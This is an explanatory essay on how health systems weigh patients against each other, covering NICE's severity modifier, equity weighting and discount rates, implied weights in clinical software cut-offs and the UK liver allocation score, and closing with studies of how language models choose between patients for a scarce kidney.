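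Hayes and colleagues, at the Office of Health Economics, tested this with 990 people in England and Wales. The drug industry's association, the ABPI, commissioned and funded the study. The researchers used a method called person trade-off, in which respondents chose between treating 100 people who would lose 20% of their future health and 100 people who would lose more, say 75%, with the same gain for everyone treated. The researchers then added people to the rejected group until the respondent had no preference between the two groups. Someone who had no preference between treating 150 mildly ill people and 100 severely ill people had given the severely ill a weight of 1.5.

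| Proportional shortfall | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

NICE's weights here are those for proportional shortfall alone. In a separate task, respondents on average placed the start of "severe" at a 48% loss and "very severe" at 64%, while NICE's thresholds are 85% and 95%. The researchers prefer the medians because a few extreme answers pull up the means. They concluded that public concern for severity starts at much smaller losses than NICE's modifier does.

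The direction of this finding is more convincing than the exact weights. In pilot interviews that began with the mildest comparison, many people reached the maximum weight while the illness was still only moderate, so the team began the main survey with the most severe. They argue that this makes their weights conservative, but it also means the weights depend on the order of the questions. Graduates made up 61% of the sample, against 34% of the population. All the shortfalls were undiscounted, so they can't be compared directly with NICE's absolute cut-offs, and the patients in the trade-off questions were all 45. The journal version, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026), calls for further work on discounting and on other ages before anyone treats the interpretation as confirmed.

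These answers are also difficult to turn into policy. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, examined 39 NICE appraisal decisions and found an average proportional shortfall of 0.59. Under the public's cut-offs, the average appraisal would count as severe. Giving most new medicines a weight of around 1.6 would have much the same effect as raising the threshold for all of them, which the survey's respondents were not asked to approve. Sixty per cent of them agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on severely ill patients, but 65% also agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible regardless of who receives it.

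Another survey found less support for favouring the worse-off. In *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) gave 905 UK adults 15 choices between pairs of conditions that differed in several respects. People wanted to help patients who had no other treatment, even if this considerably reduced total health. Otherwise they tended to favour conditions with better prospects, such as curable illnesses and those that left patients able to look after themselves. Only a subgroup consistently favoured the worse-off. Hayes and colleagues asked almost only about severity, which probably made it seem more important to respondents.

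NICE has not changed its cut-offs while it gathers its own evidence. Its board reviewed the severity modifier in September 2024, two months before the Office of Health Economics published its report, and decided that no change was needed. NICE pointed out that 16 of the 19 appraisals using the extra weight had ended in a recommendation. These included treatments for cystic fibrosis and chronic hepatitis that would not have qualified under the old end-of-life rule.

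In 2025 NICE commissioned a public dialogue, in which 23 of 30 recruits completed all ten hours of workshops. Many of them supported extra weight for severe illness from the start, but became more hesitant when they learned that the money comes out of other patients' care. Participants found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary, and some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale. They reached no consensus on whether to make the modifier more generous. A larger survey to measure the weights began its main phase in January 2026, and its final report is due at the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). Until then, an AI system can follow the published severity rule, but nobody can claim with much confidence that the rule matches public preferences.

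### Equity weights

An equity weight is a multiplier on health gains that depends on who receives them, such as a higher weight for people in poor areas. The severity modifier unintentionally includes a slight equity weight. Analysts compare patients with the general population, but people in poorer groups would live shorter lives even without the condition. For a disease that mostly affects these groups, the comparison counts some of the effects of poverty as effects of the disease and overstates its severity. Wailoo considers this probably acceptable for now, but warns that it will need attention if NICE introduces explicit weights for social disadvantage.

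Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis is the main method for applying such weights deliberately. It adds two things to an ordinary analysis, a breakdown of who gains and who loses, and a stated degree of dislike for inequality. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much health each social group can expect over a lifetime.
2. Divide the treatment's QALY gains among the groups, allowing for who has the disease and who would actually get the treatment.
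3. Divide the opportunity cost among the groups in the same way, according to who uses the services that would lose money.
4. Weight each group's net change by how badly off the group is, and add up the results.

Suppose a screening programme produces 300 QALYs, but its cost displaces 280 QALYs of other care. People in the richer half of the population are more likely to attend screening, while people in the poorer half rely more on the services that would be cut.

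| Group | Lifetime QALYs per person | QALYs gained | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 60 | 100 | 160 | −60 |
| Richer half | 75 | 200 | 120 | +80 |
| Everyone | | 300 | 280 | +20 |

An ordinary analysis approves the programme, because total health rises by 20 QALYs. To bring in inequality, economists commonly use a parameter, ε, from the work of the economist Anthony Atkinson. For changes that are small compared with lifetime health, the weight on a group's QALYs is:

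equity weight = (lifetime health of the best-off group ÷ lifetime health of this group)^ε

At ε = 0, everyone's weight is 1, so the programme still has a net gain of 20 QALYs. At ε = 1, the poorer half has a weight of 75 ÷ 60, or 1.25, so its loss counts as 75 QALYs and the programme passes with a net gain of 5. At ε = 2, the weight is about 1.56, so the loss counts as 94 and the programme fails with a net loss of 14. The decision changes from pass to fail at an ε of about 1.3.

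The method does not determine the right value of ε. A survey in England by the economist Matthew Robson and colleagues, published in 2017, estimated it at about 11, which in this example would make one QALY for the poorer half worth almost 12 for the richer half. Yet most participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue opposed using the severity modifier to give disadvantaged groups extra weight, preferring to treat people equally whatever their background. A small number of younger participants from minority ethnic backgrounds strongly disagreed. The gap between the survey and the majority view in the dialogue is far larger than any dispute over the severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7, and anyone who builds a value of ε into software is taking a side.

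NICE has not set a numerical weight for health inequalities. When its committees apply the threshold flexibly because of these inequalities, they need robust evidence of a substantial effect, must consider the care that other patients would lose, and must give their reasons. They may be more forgiving of weak evidence if social barriers to care or research caused the weakness. They must not restrict a treatment to particular social groups on grounds of inequality. In ordinary appraisals, severity is the only consideration for which NICE has published both a numerical definition and a weight.

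### Value sets and discount rates

Anyone who calculates a shortfall also has to choose a set of utilities and a discount rate, and these technical choices change who gets priority.

NICE changed the utilities in August 2026. The EQ-5D questionnaire asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The older version, the EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers to each question, and the newer EQ-5D-5L offers five. The new UK value set, which converts the answers into utilities, generally gives ill health a utility closer to that of full health than the old one did, so relieving symptoms produces fewer QALYs. Before adopting it, NICE commissioned one study of its effect on QALYs and ICERs and another of its effect on severity weights.

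NICE defended the new values as a more accurate measure of health benefit and promised to offset any negative impact by promoting flexibilities already in its methods.

The effect on severity weights is small. When Wailoo and colleagues recalculated the 39 appraisal decisions, only one changed band, with its weight dropping from 1.7 to 1.2. Proportional shortfall fell in all but one decision, because the new values raise scores for poor health more than for good health, narrowing the gap between patients and everyone else. For the 62-year-olds in the official guide, the QALYs expected in good health rise from 11.96 to 12.69, so an absolute shortfall of 12 becomes barely possible at that age.

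The March 2026 manual still instructs companies to use the older values, so an AI system that relied on that edition alone would apply the correct severity bands to outdated utilities.

Discounting has a larger effect on severity. NICE reduces future QALYs by 3.5% for each year of delay, so a year of full health 20 years from now counts as about half a QALY today. At that rate, even someone who lived forever in full health would have fewer than 30 discounted QALYs, so Chloe's 40 must be undiscounted.

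Suppose that Chloe would otherwise have had 40 years in full health, which discounting reduces to 22.1 QALYs. If her illness lowers her utility to 0.525 for all 40 years, her absolute shortfall is 10.5 QALYs. If it leaves her in full health but kills her after 21 years, the shortfall is only 6.9, because the years she loses are the furthest in the future and so are discounted most. She loses 19 undiscounted QALYs in both cases, but neither discounted shortfall qualifies for extra weight.

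Hayes and colleagues object to discounting in severity calculations. They see no logic in giving priority to people who stand to lose a lot of future health while giving less weight to losses the further ahead they fall. They also point out that two conditions with the same undiscounted loss can get different weights, depending on whether they shorten life or reduce its quality. The main argument for discounting is consistency, since NICE's cost-effectiveness models already discount QALYs. Wailoo recommends a 3.5% discount rate for every severity calculation, even in the unusual appraisals where a committee accepts 1.5% for costs and benefits, so that the same test applies to all conditions.

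The NHS rate matches the one the Treasury has used since 2003 to judge public spending. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the Treasury's formula, which adds together people's impatience, an allowance for growing incomes and an allowance for risk. None of these terms measures how people value health. The Treasury is now cutting its rate to 3%. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (November 2026), the consultant Hayden Holmes calls the basis for NICE's own rate unclear.

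If NICE followed the Treasury and cut its discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, some severity weights would change even if the severity rule stayed the same. For example, suppose a child has a condition that will lower her utility from 1 to 0.55 for 60 years. Her absolute shortfall is 11.6 QALYs at 3.5%, which gives a weight of 1, but 12.8 QALYs at 3%, which gives a weight of 1.2.

### Testing an AI system against these numbers

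Simple arithmetic is enough to check a system's choices against a published weight. For a condition like Amara's, 10 QALYs should count the same as 12 QALYs for people whose condition gets no extra weight. A system that follows the rule should therefore choose 10 QALYs for Amara's group over 11 for the others, but not over 13. If it chooses Amara's group both times, its implied weight is above 1.3. For Brian's group, 10 QALYs should count the same as 17 for the others.

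The steps between the bands also need testing. A system that has learned a smooth preference for sicker patients might match NICE's weights on average but give extra priority at a proportional shortfall of 0.7, where NICE gives none, and too little at 0.95. Some members of the public would prefer the smooth version, but NICE has not adopted it.

These comparisons are meaningful only if the tester fixes the edition of the rule, the value set and the discount rate in advance. NICE wrote the weights for appraising medicines, so a hospital that wants to use them for a waiting list must also make that decision openly. The check is much weaker for social disadvantage. An auditor can calculate the equity weight implied by a system's choices, but NICE has published no figure to compare it with.

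## Hidden weights in scores, cut-offs and allocation algorithms

NICE publishes its severity weights as numbers, which makes them easy to check, but most clinical software comes with no such list. Its developers choose, usually for technical reasons, an outcome to predict, a period to predict it over and a score at which staff should act. Together those choices determine the software's implied weights, the rates at which it trades one patient's health against another's.

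Suppose a program recommends Dev for the last place in a rehabilitation scheme, where he would gain 2 QALYs, ahead of Ellen, who would gain 3. An auditor reruns the program with larger gains entered for Ellen, and the recommendation switches to her at 4 QALYs. The program therefore counts each of Dev's QALYs twice as much as each of Ellen's, an implied weight of 2.

A prediction error could have led to the same recommendation. If the program had wrongly forecast a gain of 3.5 QALYs for Dev, he would have come first even with equal weights. Better data would correct that error. Bias is an error or disadvantage that consistently affects one group, such as forecasts that are too low for women. An implied weight can cause bias, but it can also exist when every forecast is correct. To find out which problem a system has, an investigator compares its forecasts with patients' actual outcomes. If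 the forecasts were right and the ranking still breaks the public rule, a more accurate model won't help.

### The price of health in a cut-off

Many programs predict the probability that a patient has a disease and recommend treatment above a cut-off. The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out in the 1970s where a rational cut-off should lie, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the result. Let b be the QALYs that treatment gives a patient who has the disease, and h the QALYs it costs a patient who doesn't. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the expected gain is p × b and the expected loss is (1 − p) × h. The two are equal at the cut-off:

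p* = h ÷ (b + h)

A hypothetical treatment gives 0.2 QALYs to people with the disease and takes 0.01 QALYs from people without it. Doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.048. This cut-off is low because the possible benefit is 20 times the possible harm.

The weights can also be worked out from the cut-off. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* shows that a single cut-off can replace a full set of utilities for correct and incorrect classifications, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. Anyone who sets a cut-off therefore also sets a ratio of benefit to harm. At 0.5 the two are equal, and at 0.1 the benefit is nine times the harm.

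Pauker and Kassirer's cut-off balances benefit and harm to the patient. If the treatment also costs c for everyone who gets it, other patients lose c ÷ λ QALYs, where λ is the cost-effectiveness threshold. Treatment is then worthwhile when p × b − (1 − p) × h is greater than c ÷ λ, which moves the cut-off to:

p* = (c/λ + h) ÷ (b + h)

Rearranging the formula gives the threshold that any cut-off implies:

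λ = c ÷ (p*b − (1 − p*)h)

Sinclair, Cook and colleagues also pointed out in 2001 that nobody can calculate a treatment threshold that includes costs without putting a money value on preventing the illness. A hospital that installs software with a ready-made cut-off has accepted such a value, even if nobody there has worked it out.

If the invented treatment costs £600, a threshold of £30,000 per QALY gives a cut-off of 0.03 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.14. Other cut-offs imply very different thresholds:

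| Cut-off supplied with the software | Implied λ, per QALY |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | £14,100 |
| 0.14 | £30,900 |
| 0.10 | £54,500 |
| 0.06 | £230,800 |
| 0.048 or lower | None |

(The last row has no answer because, at those probabilities, treatment does the average patient no good at any price.)

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of the disease. Treating them all would cost £600,000 and add 32 QALYs, while the same money would buy 20 QALYs elsewhere at £30,000 each. With a cut-off of 0.25, they would not get the treatment. Treating another 1,000 patients, each with a 12% chance, would cost the same but add only 15 QALYs, so other patients would lose more than these gain. With a cut-off of 0.10, treatment would still be recommended. Either cut-off could be used with the same model, and the usual accuracy measures for prediction models would be the same for both, because they depend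 on the predicted probabilities and not on the cut-off.

A cut-off of 0.10 could be about right if the disease were severe enough for NICE's highest weight, 1.7, and the hospital had openly adopted that weight for this decision. A threshold of £30,000 would then in effect rise to £51,000, and the correct cut-off would be about 0.104.

The calculation also depends heavily on the estimates of benefit (b) and harm (h). If the hospital using 0.25 believes the treatment gives only 0.1 QALYs to people with the disease, its implied λ is about £34,300, which is inside NICE's range. Its cut-off then reflects a low estimate of the treatment's benefit rather than a low value placed on health, and its dispute with its critics is about clinical evidence. An auditor therefore needs to ask for the developer's estimates of benefit and harm before calculating λ. If the developer never made any, the auditor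 can use the best published estimates. The implied λ is then the value the hospital would have to place on a QALY for its cut-off to make sense.

Researchers already infer hidden weights from official guidelines. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* assumes that a guideline's cut-off is rational and works back to the trade-off between benefit and cost that would justify it. It acknowledges that guideline writers also consider other factors, including the burden of disease and the alternative treatments available.

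The formula needs adjusting when software predicts a future event instead of an existing disease. Everyone who takes a blood thinner to prevent a second clot risks bleeding, including those who would otherwise have had the clot. For these cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile above a clot risk of 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5%.

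The patient, rather than a rule for sharing a budget, should set that second weight, because any clot or bleed would happen to her. A single cut-off combines her private choice between benefit and harm with the public choice between benefit and cost, and nobody can tell the two apart from the number alone.

### Cut-offs chosen for statistical reasons

Developers often set cut-offs without considering benefit, harm or cost. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a model for American veterans leaving hospital. The researchers took their cut-offs from bends in the ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on where to set such a cut-off, and they recommend judging models by net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true cases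 caught after weighting the false alarms at a stated rate.

One popular method, Youden's index, picks the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of sick patients it catches and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this cut-off always equals the proportion of patients who have the disease. It will be 0.25 in a hospital where 25% of the patients tested have the disease, and 0.10 in one where 10% do. For the £600 treatment, the same software set up by the same method therefore implies a threshold of £14,100 per QALY in the first hospital and £54,500 in the second, a nearly fourfold difference that nobody in either hospital decided on.

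Weights can also enter during training, through the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes. When a disease is rare, a model can score well by predicting that everybody is healthy. Developers often prevent this by multiplying the penalty for a missed case, say by ten. That inflates the model's probabilities, so a patient whose real chance of disease is 1 in 11 gets a prediction of 50%. If a hospital then treats everyone with a prediction above 50%, it treats everyone with a real chance above 9%. For the £600 treatment, that implies £66,000 per QALY. The developer can avoid this by converting the predictions back into real probabilities, but a buyer who sees only the 50% cannot tell that it needs converting.

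Models that predict an amount, such as a patient's future bills, also contain hidden weights. Most such models minimise squared error, so one error of £10,000 counts as much as a hundred errors of £1,000. Patients with extreme bills therefore strongly influence everyone else's scores.

Some programs sort patients into three groups. Pauker and Kassirer extended their work to this case in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They set one cut-off between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating straight away. Each cut-off implies its own threshold, and the two thresholds can differ.

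### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known hidden weight in health care came from the choice of outcome. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing support and easier appointments. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, including their scores and later health.

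The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

The algorithm's inputs did not include race. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software correctly forecast this lower spending, and the hospital took the forecast to mean that Black patients needed less care.

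A Black patient with 4.8 conditions got the same score as a white patient with 3.8, so the score implicitly gave each of the Black patient's conditions about 0.79 times the weight of a white patient's. A count of conditions is a crude measure of need, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that it is below 1. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis would give a disadvantaged group a weight above 1. The hospital would not have found the problem by checking the accuracy of the cost predictions, even separately for each race.

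The hospital described its programme as help for the patients with the greatest needs, and by that standard cost was the wrong thing to predict. Insurers pay for such programmes partly to avoid expensive hospital stays, and a manager with only that aim might want the costliest patients. Even then, a high forecast shows who will be expensive, but not whose costs extra nursing would reduce.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data to see how much the target mattered. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second target probably still understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because they have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.

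The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a prediction target that combined cost with health. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. News reports identified the developer as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Optum replied that the score was only one of several things doctors should consider.

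A 2024 federal rule gave hospitals and insurers that take federal money until May 2025 to start looking for clinical tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Race was not among this algorithm's inputs, so a search for it would have found nothing. The study examined software from more than a decade ago, and its figures are little guide to what Optum sells now, but any developer can repeat the mistake by substituting a convenient outcome for the one that matters.

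### How the UK's liver score works

In the UK, a formula decides who gets the first offer of many donated livers. On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation. About 70% of people who join the non-emergency list for a liver alone get one within two years. Livers are the scarce resource here, so NICE's threshold does not apply. The opportunity cost of a liver is the health that the next patient loses by not getting it.

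Until 2018 livers went to the nearest transplant centre, which usually gave them to the patient in greatest need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to find a better method. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025) records the group's instructions to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joins the list.

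The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three options for allocating donor livers. Choosing by need puts the sickest patients first. Choosing by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant, who tend to be less sick. Choosing by benefit favours those who would gain the most extra life, meaning people who would die soon without a transplant but do well with one. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how NHS Blood and Transplant compared the options by simulation, using past patients whose records had not been used to build the models. In the simulation, choosing by benefit led to the fewest deaths and the most life years, and it became the basis of the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018.

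The Transplant Benefit Score comes from two survival models. The first predicts how long a patient would live on the waiting list without a transplant. The second predicts how long the patient would live with the particular liver on offer. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood results and type of disease, and six about the donor. Both models stop counting after five years:

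Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant, within the next five years

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline, the offer passes down the list. A score cannot exceed 1,826, the number of days in five years. The British Liver Trust explains the calculation more simply, as the difference in a person's chances of being alive in five years. Counting days is a finer measure, because it distinguishes a patient who would die next month from one who would die in four years.

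The score does not decide who gets every liver. Emergency patients, some children and people who need several organs are given priority before the score is applied. The score also covers only livers from donors who were declared brain-dead. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to regional centres, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

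### Why older patients score higher

A score based on years of life gained ought to favour the young. In 2024 researchers tested this with records from the transplant unit in Edinburgh and simulated data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease the unit had assessed since 2002, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the transplant list. The researchers compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49. The two groups were equally ill by three standard measures of severity, from the UK, continental Europe and the United States.

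| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive after a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups' scores overlapped little. Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to meet the minimum severity for joining the list. Many younger patients had to become critically ill before they scored that high. The American and European systems did not favour either age group.

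The five-year limit can produce this result even when every prediction is correct. Two hypothetical patients whose prospects without a transplant match the medians above can illustrate this.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Years alive with a transplant | 12 | 30 |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Years gained, discounted at NICE's 3.5% | 9.1 | 16.4 |
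| Years gained within five years | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains more than twice as much as the older one. Within the first five years, the older patient gains more, because both would survive that long with the operation and the gain depends only on how soon they would have died without it. Counting only those five years implicitly gives every later year of life a weight of zero. Under NICE's discount rate, a year that begins five years from now still counts as 0.84 of a year today.

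Extending the limit from five years to ten would still leave the older patient ahead, by 9.3 years to 7.6. The order changes only when the limit passes 13.7 years. Real patients' survival varies much more than these single figures, so in practice the change would be more gradual as the limit rises, but a ten-year limit may not remove the age effect.

In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues use the score as an example of a gap between what software predicts and what its designers care about. The official policy defines benefit as a difference in expected survival, with no time limit. The designers limited the calculation to five years because longer records were not readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that this limit would understate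 what younger people gain.

Narayanan and colleagues also argue that the score hardly measures benefit. Almost everyone who gets a transplant is likely to survive most of the next five years, so the second model predicts nearly the same survival for each patient. The Edinburgh figures support this argument. Predicted survival differs between the two age groups by 26 days with a transplant and by 598 days without one. The ranking therefore depends mostly on need, although the scheme's stated principle is benefit.

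The first model predicts that younger patients will live much longer without a transplant than older patients whom other measures rate equally ill, and the five-year limit does not explain this difference. Older bodies may cope less well with the same disease. Part of the difference could also be an error. Patients leave the waiting-list records when they get a transplant. If hospitals used to operate quickly on the sickest young people, the long waits in the records would come from healthier ones, and the model would overestimate how long sicker young patients would survive without a transplant. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may affect the predictions. Better data would correct such an error, but setting the time limit requires deciding how much later years should count.

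The first version of the score made a clear prediction error. If a patient's record was changed from no cancer to liver cancer and nothing else changed, the predicted survival without a transplant went up. Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years, until NHS Blood and Transplant revised the calculation in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error came from using separate models for patients with and without cancer, built on different sets of patients. They compare it with an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a hospital that acted on the low-risk rating would have removed the care that kept them alive.

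### The case for the score

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by pointing to its effect on deaths. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that it must prevent people from dying on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues, several of whom work for NHS Blood and Transplant, found that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. Patients also lived longer from the day they joined the list. The Edinburgh researchers acknowledge that death rates on the list became equal across ages, which is itself a reasonable definition of fairness.

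Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows patients up to September 2025. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the non-emergency list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The figure within two years of joining was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the worst results may be weak evidence about the score. But the scheme introduced national sharing in place of regional sharing at the same time as the score, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that this change alone might have saved lives.

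Timing is a better argument for putting the older patient first. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but a younger patient who misses one liver may get another. In the invented example, the older patient will die within about eight months without a transplant, and the younger one can wait more than two years. If a second liver arrives while the younger patient can still wait, offering the first one to the older patient saves both.

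Whether to offer the older patient the first liver depends on each patient's chance of getting a later one. If the older patient has no chance of a second offer, going first gains 11.3 years but puts the younger patient's 27.6 at risk. Both orders then give the same expected years if the younger patient has a 59% chance of getting a later liver in time. If the older patient has a 30% chance of a second offer, the younger patient's chance must be 71% for the orders to be equal. About 70% of all patients on the non-emergency list get a transplant within two years, so either order could be better. But the same score applies at the next offer, so a younger patient who keeps losing to new arrivals will have a lower chance than average.

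Waiting also harms patients. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. The headline's "four times longer" refers to the growth of this gap rather than the whole wait. Transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate as they wait, which makes a successful operation less likely.

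Narayanan and colleagues list three ways to reduce the age effect. NHS Blood and Transplant could collect longer follow-up data, adjust the ranking so that recipients' ages match a target the public accepts, or remove age from the inputs. They dislike the third option because removing a sensitive input often fails to remove its influence and can make predictions worse. Removing age would also leave the five-year limit in place. Adjusting the ranking would replace a hidden weight with a stated one that somebody would have to defend. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change that favours one group will disadvantage another.

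### What the score leaves out

The score counts days alive but not how patients feel on those days. Suppose a liver disease causes a patient such severe itching that her utility is 0.4, and a transplant would raise it to 0.8. If she would survive the next five years either way, the transplant gives her 2 QALYs in that time and a score of about zero. Another patient who gains two years of life at a utility of 0.8 gets 1.6 QALYs but scores 730. Under a rule based on QALYs, the patient with itching would come first.

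NHS Blood and Transplant partly allows for such patients by other means. People whose main problem is something other than liver failure or cancer, including some with unbearable itching, join a separate list ordered by date. When a liver reaches this stage, the software makes a random draw that gives it a 10% chance of going to their list. The 10% reflects their share of new patients. Of 4,910 livers offered this way, 491 went to the separate list. Reasonable people could argue for 5% or 20%, and they know the current figure because the policy states it.

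PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, asks for quality of life to count in the main score as well. It includes the account of a patient who received a transplant at 27 and who, after a couple of years on the waiting list, had made plans to end their life. The organisations accept that quality of life is hard to compare between diseases. They also want a review of the age weighting and a clear public explanation of how much each factor counts.

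Some doctors think the cause of a patient's liver disease should also count, on moral grounds. Many younger patients were born with the disease or developed it as children, while drinking causes more of it in older people. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee wants to decide how many points a drinker should lose. They think automated systems tend to leave out considerations simply because they are hard to measure, without anyone having rejected them. A health system may have good reasons to ignore blame, but it should decide to do so explicitly.

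NHS Blood and Transplant's review of the scheme ended in late 2025. Responding to the draft report that September, PSC Support (2025) called it "deeply concerning" that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. It asked that regional centres keep control of the livers not allocated by the score until a redesigned system had proved fair, because those livers give doctors another way to help patients whom the score ranks low. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, said the changes would be led by Lisa Mumford, who heads NHS Blood and Transplant's organ donation and transplant statistics, and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Edinburgh study.

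## What language models prioritise when care is scarce

The UK's liver score has a published formula, so patients could find its five-year limit and argue about it. Nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way. They are billions of numbers set by training, none with a label such as "value of one patient's health against another's", and the companies that sell the models publish no such rate. Researchers therefore study a model much as they would a person. They describe two patients, ask who should get the treatment, change a detail and ask again.

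Developers replace their models faster than academics can publish studies of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer versions of all their models in the main studies, so a hospital would have to repeat any test on the version it planned to use.

### One kidney and two patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used questions from earlier surveys of people to test nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine now have successors. In the first experiment, two patients needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, or number of dependants. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one respect, and the other five forced a trade-off. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

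Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the patients differed in one respect, the models mostly sided with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. But Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependants, while most people favoured the one with more.

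The second experiment looked at how the models combined several factors. It used eight invented patients, each aged 30 or 70, drinking once a month or five times a day, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. It compared the models' choices in all 28 possible pairings with those of 289 people. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

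Philosophers call this a lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. No finite weight can represent such a priority. Under NICE's severity weight of 1.7, by contrast, a large enough gain for a less ill patient always outweighs a smaller gain for a more severely ill one. But each factor in this experiment had only two levels, so a large finite weight would have produced the same answers.

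A preference for the 30-year-old is also hard to interpret. A younger patient can usually expect more years from a transplant, and a heavy drinker may do worse after one, so a model that only counted QALYs might make the same choices. These cases therefore don't show whether a model's choices reflect its predictions of how patients will do or the weight it gives to age and drinking themselves.

A third set of cases listed expected years gained as a separate factor. When one patient was better on every factor, typically over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In cases that an earlier team had designed to divide people, most models often chose the patient that only a minority of people chose. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain, which fits a rule based on QALYs. They also gave more weight to the hours a patient would work after the transplant,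 which neither NICE's severity modifier nor the liver score includes.

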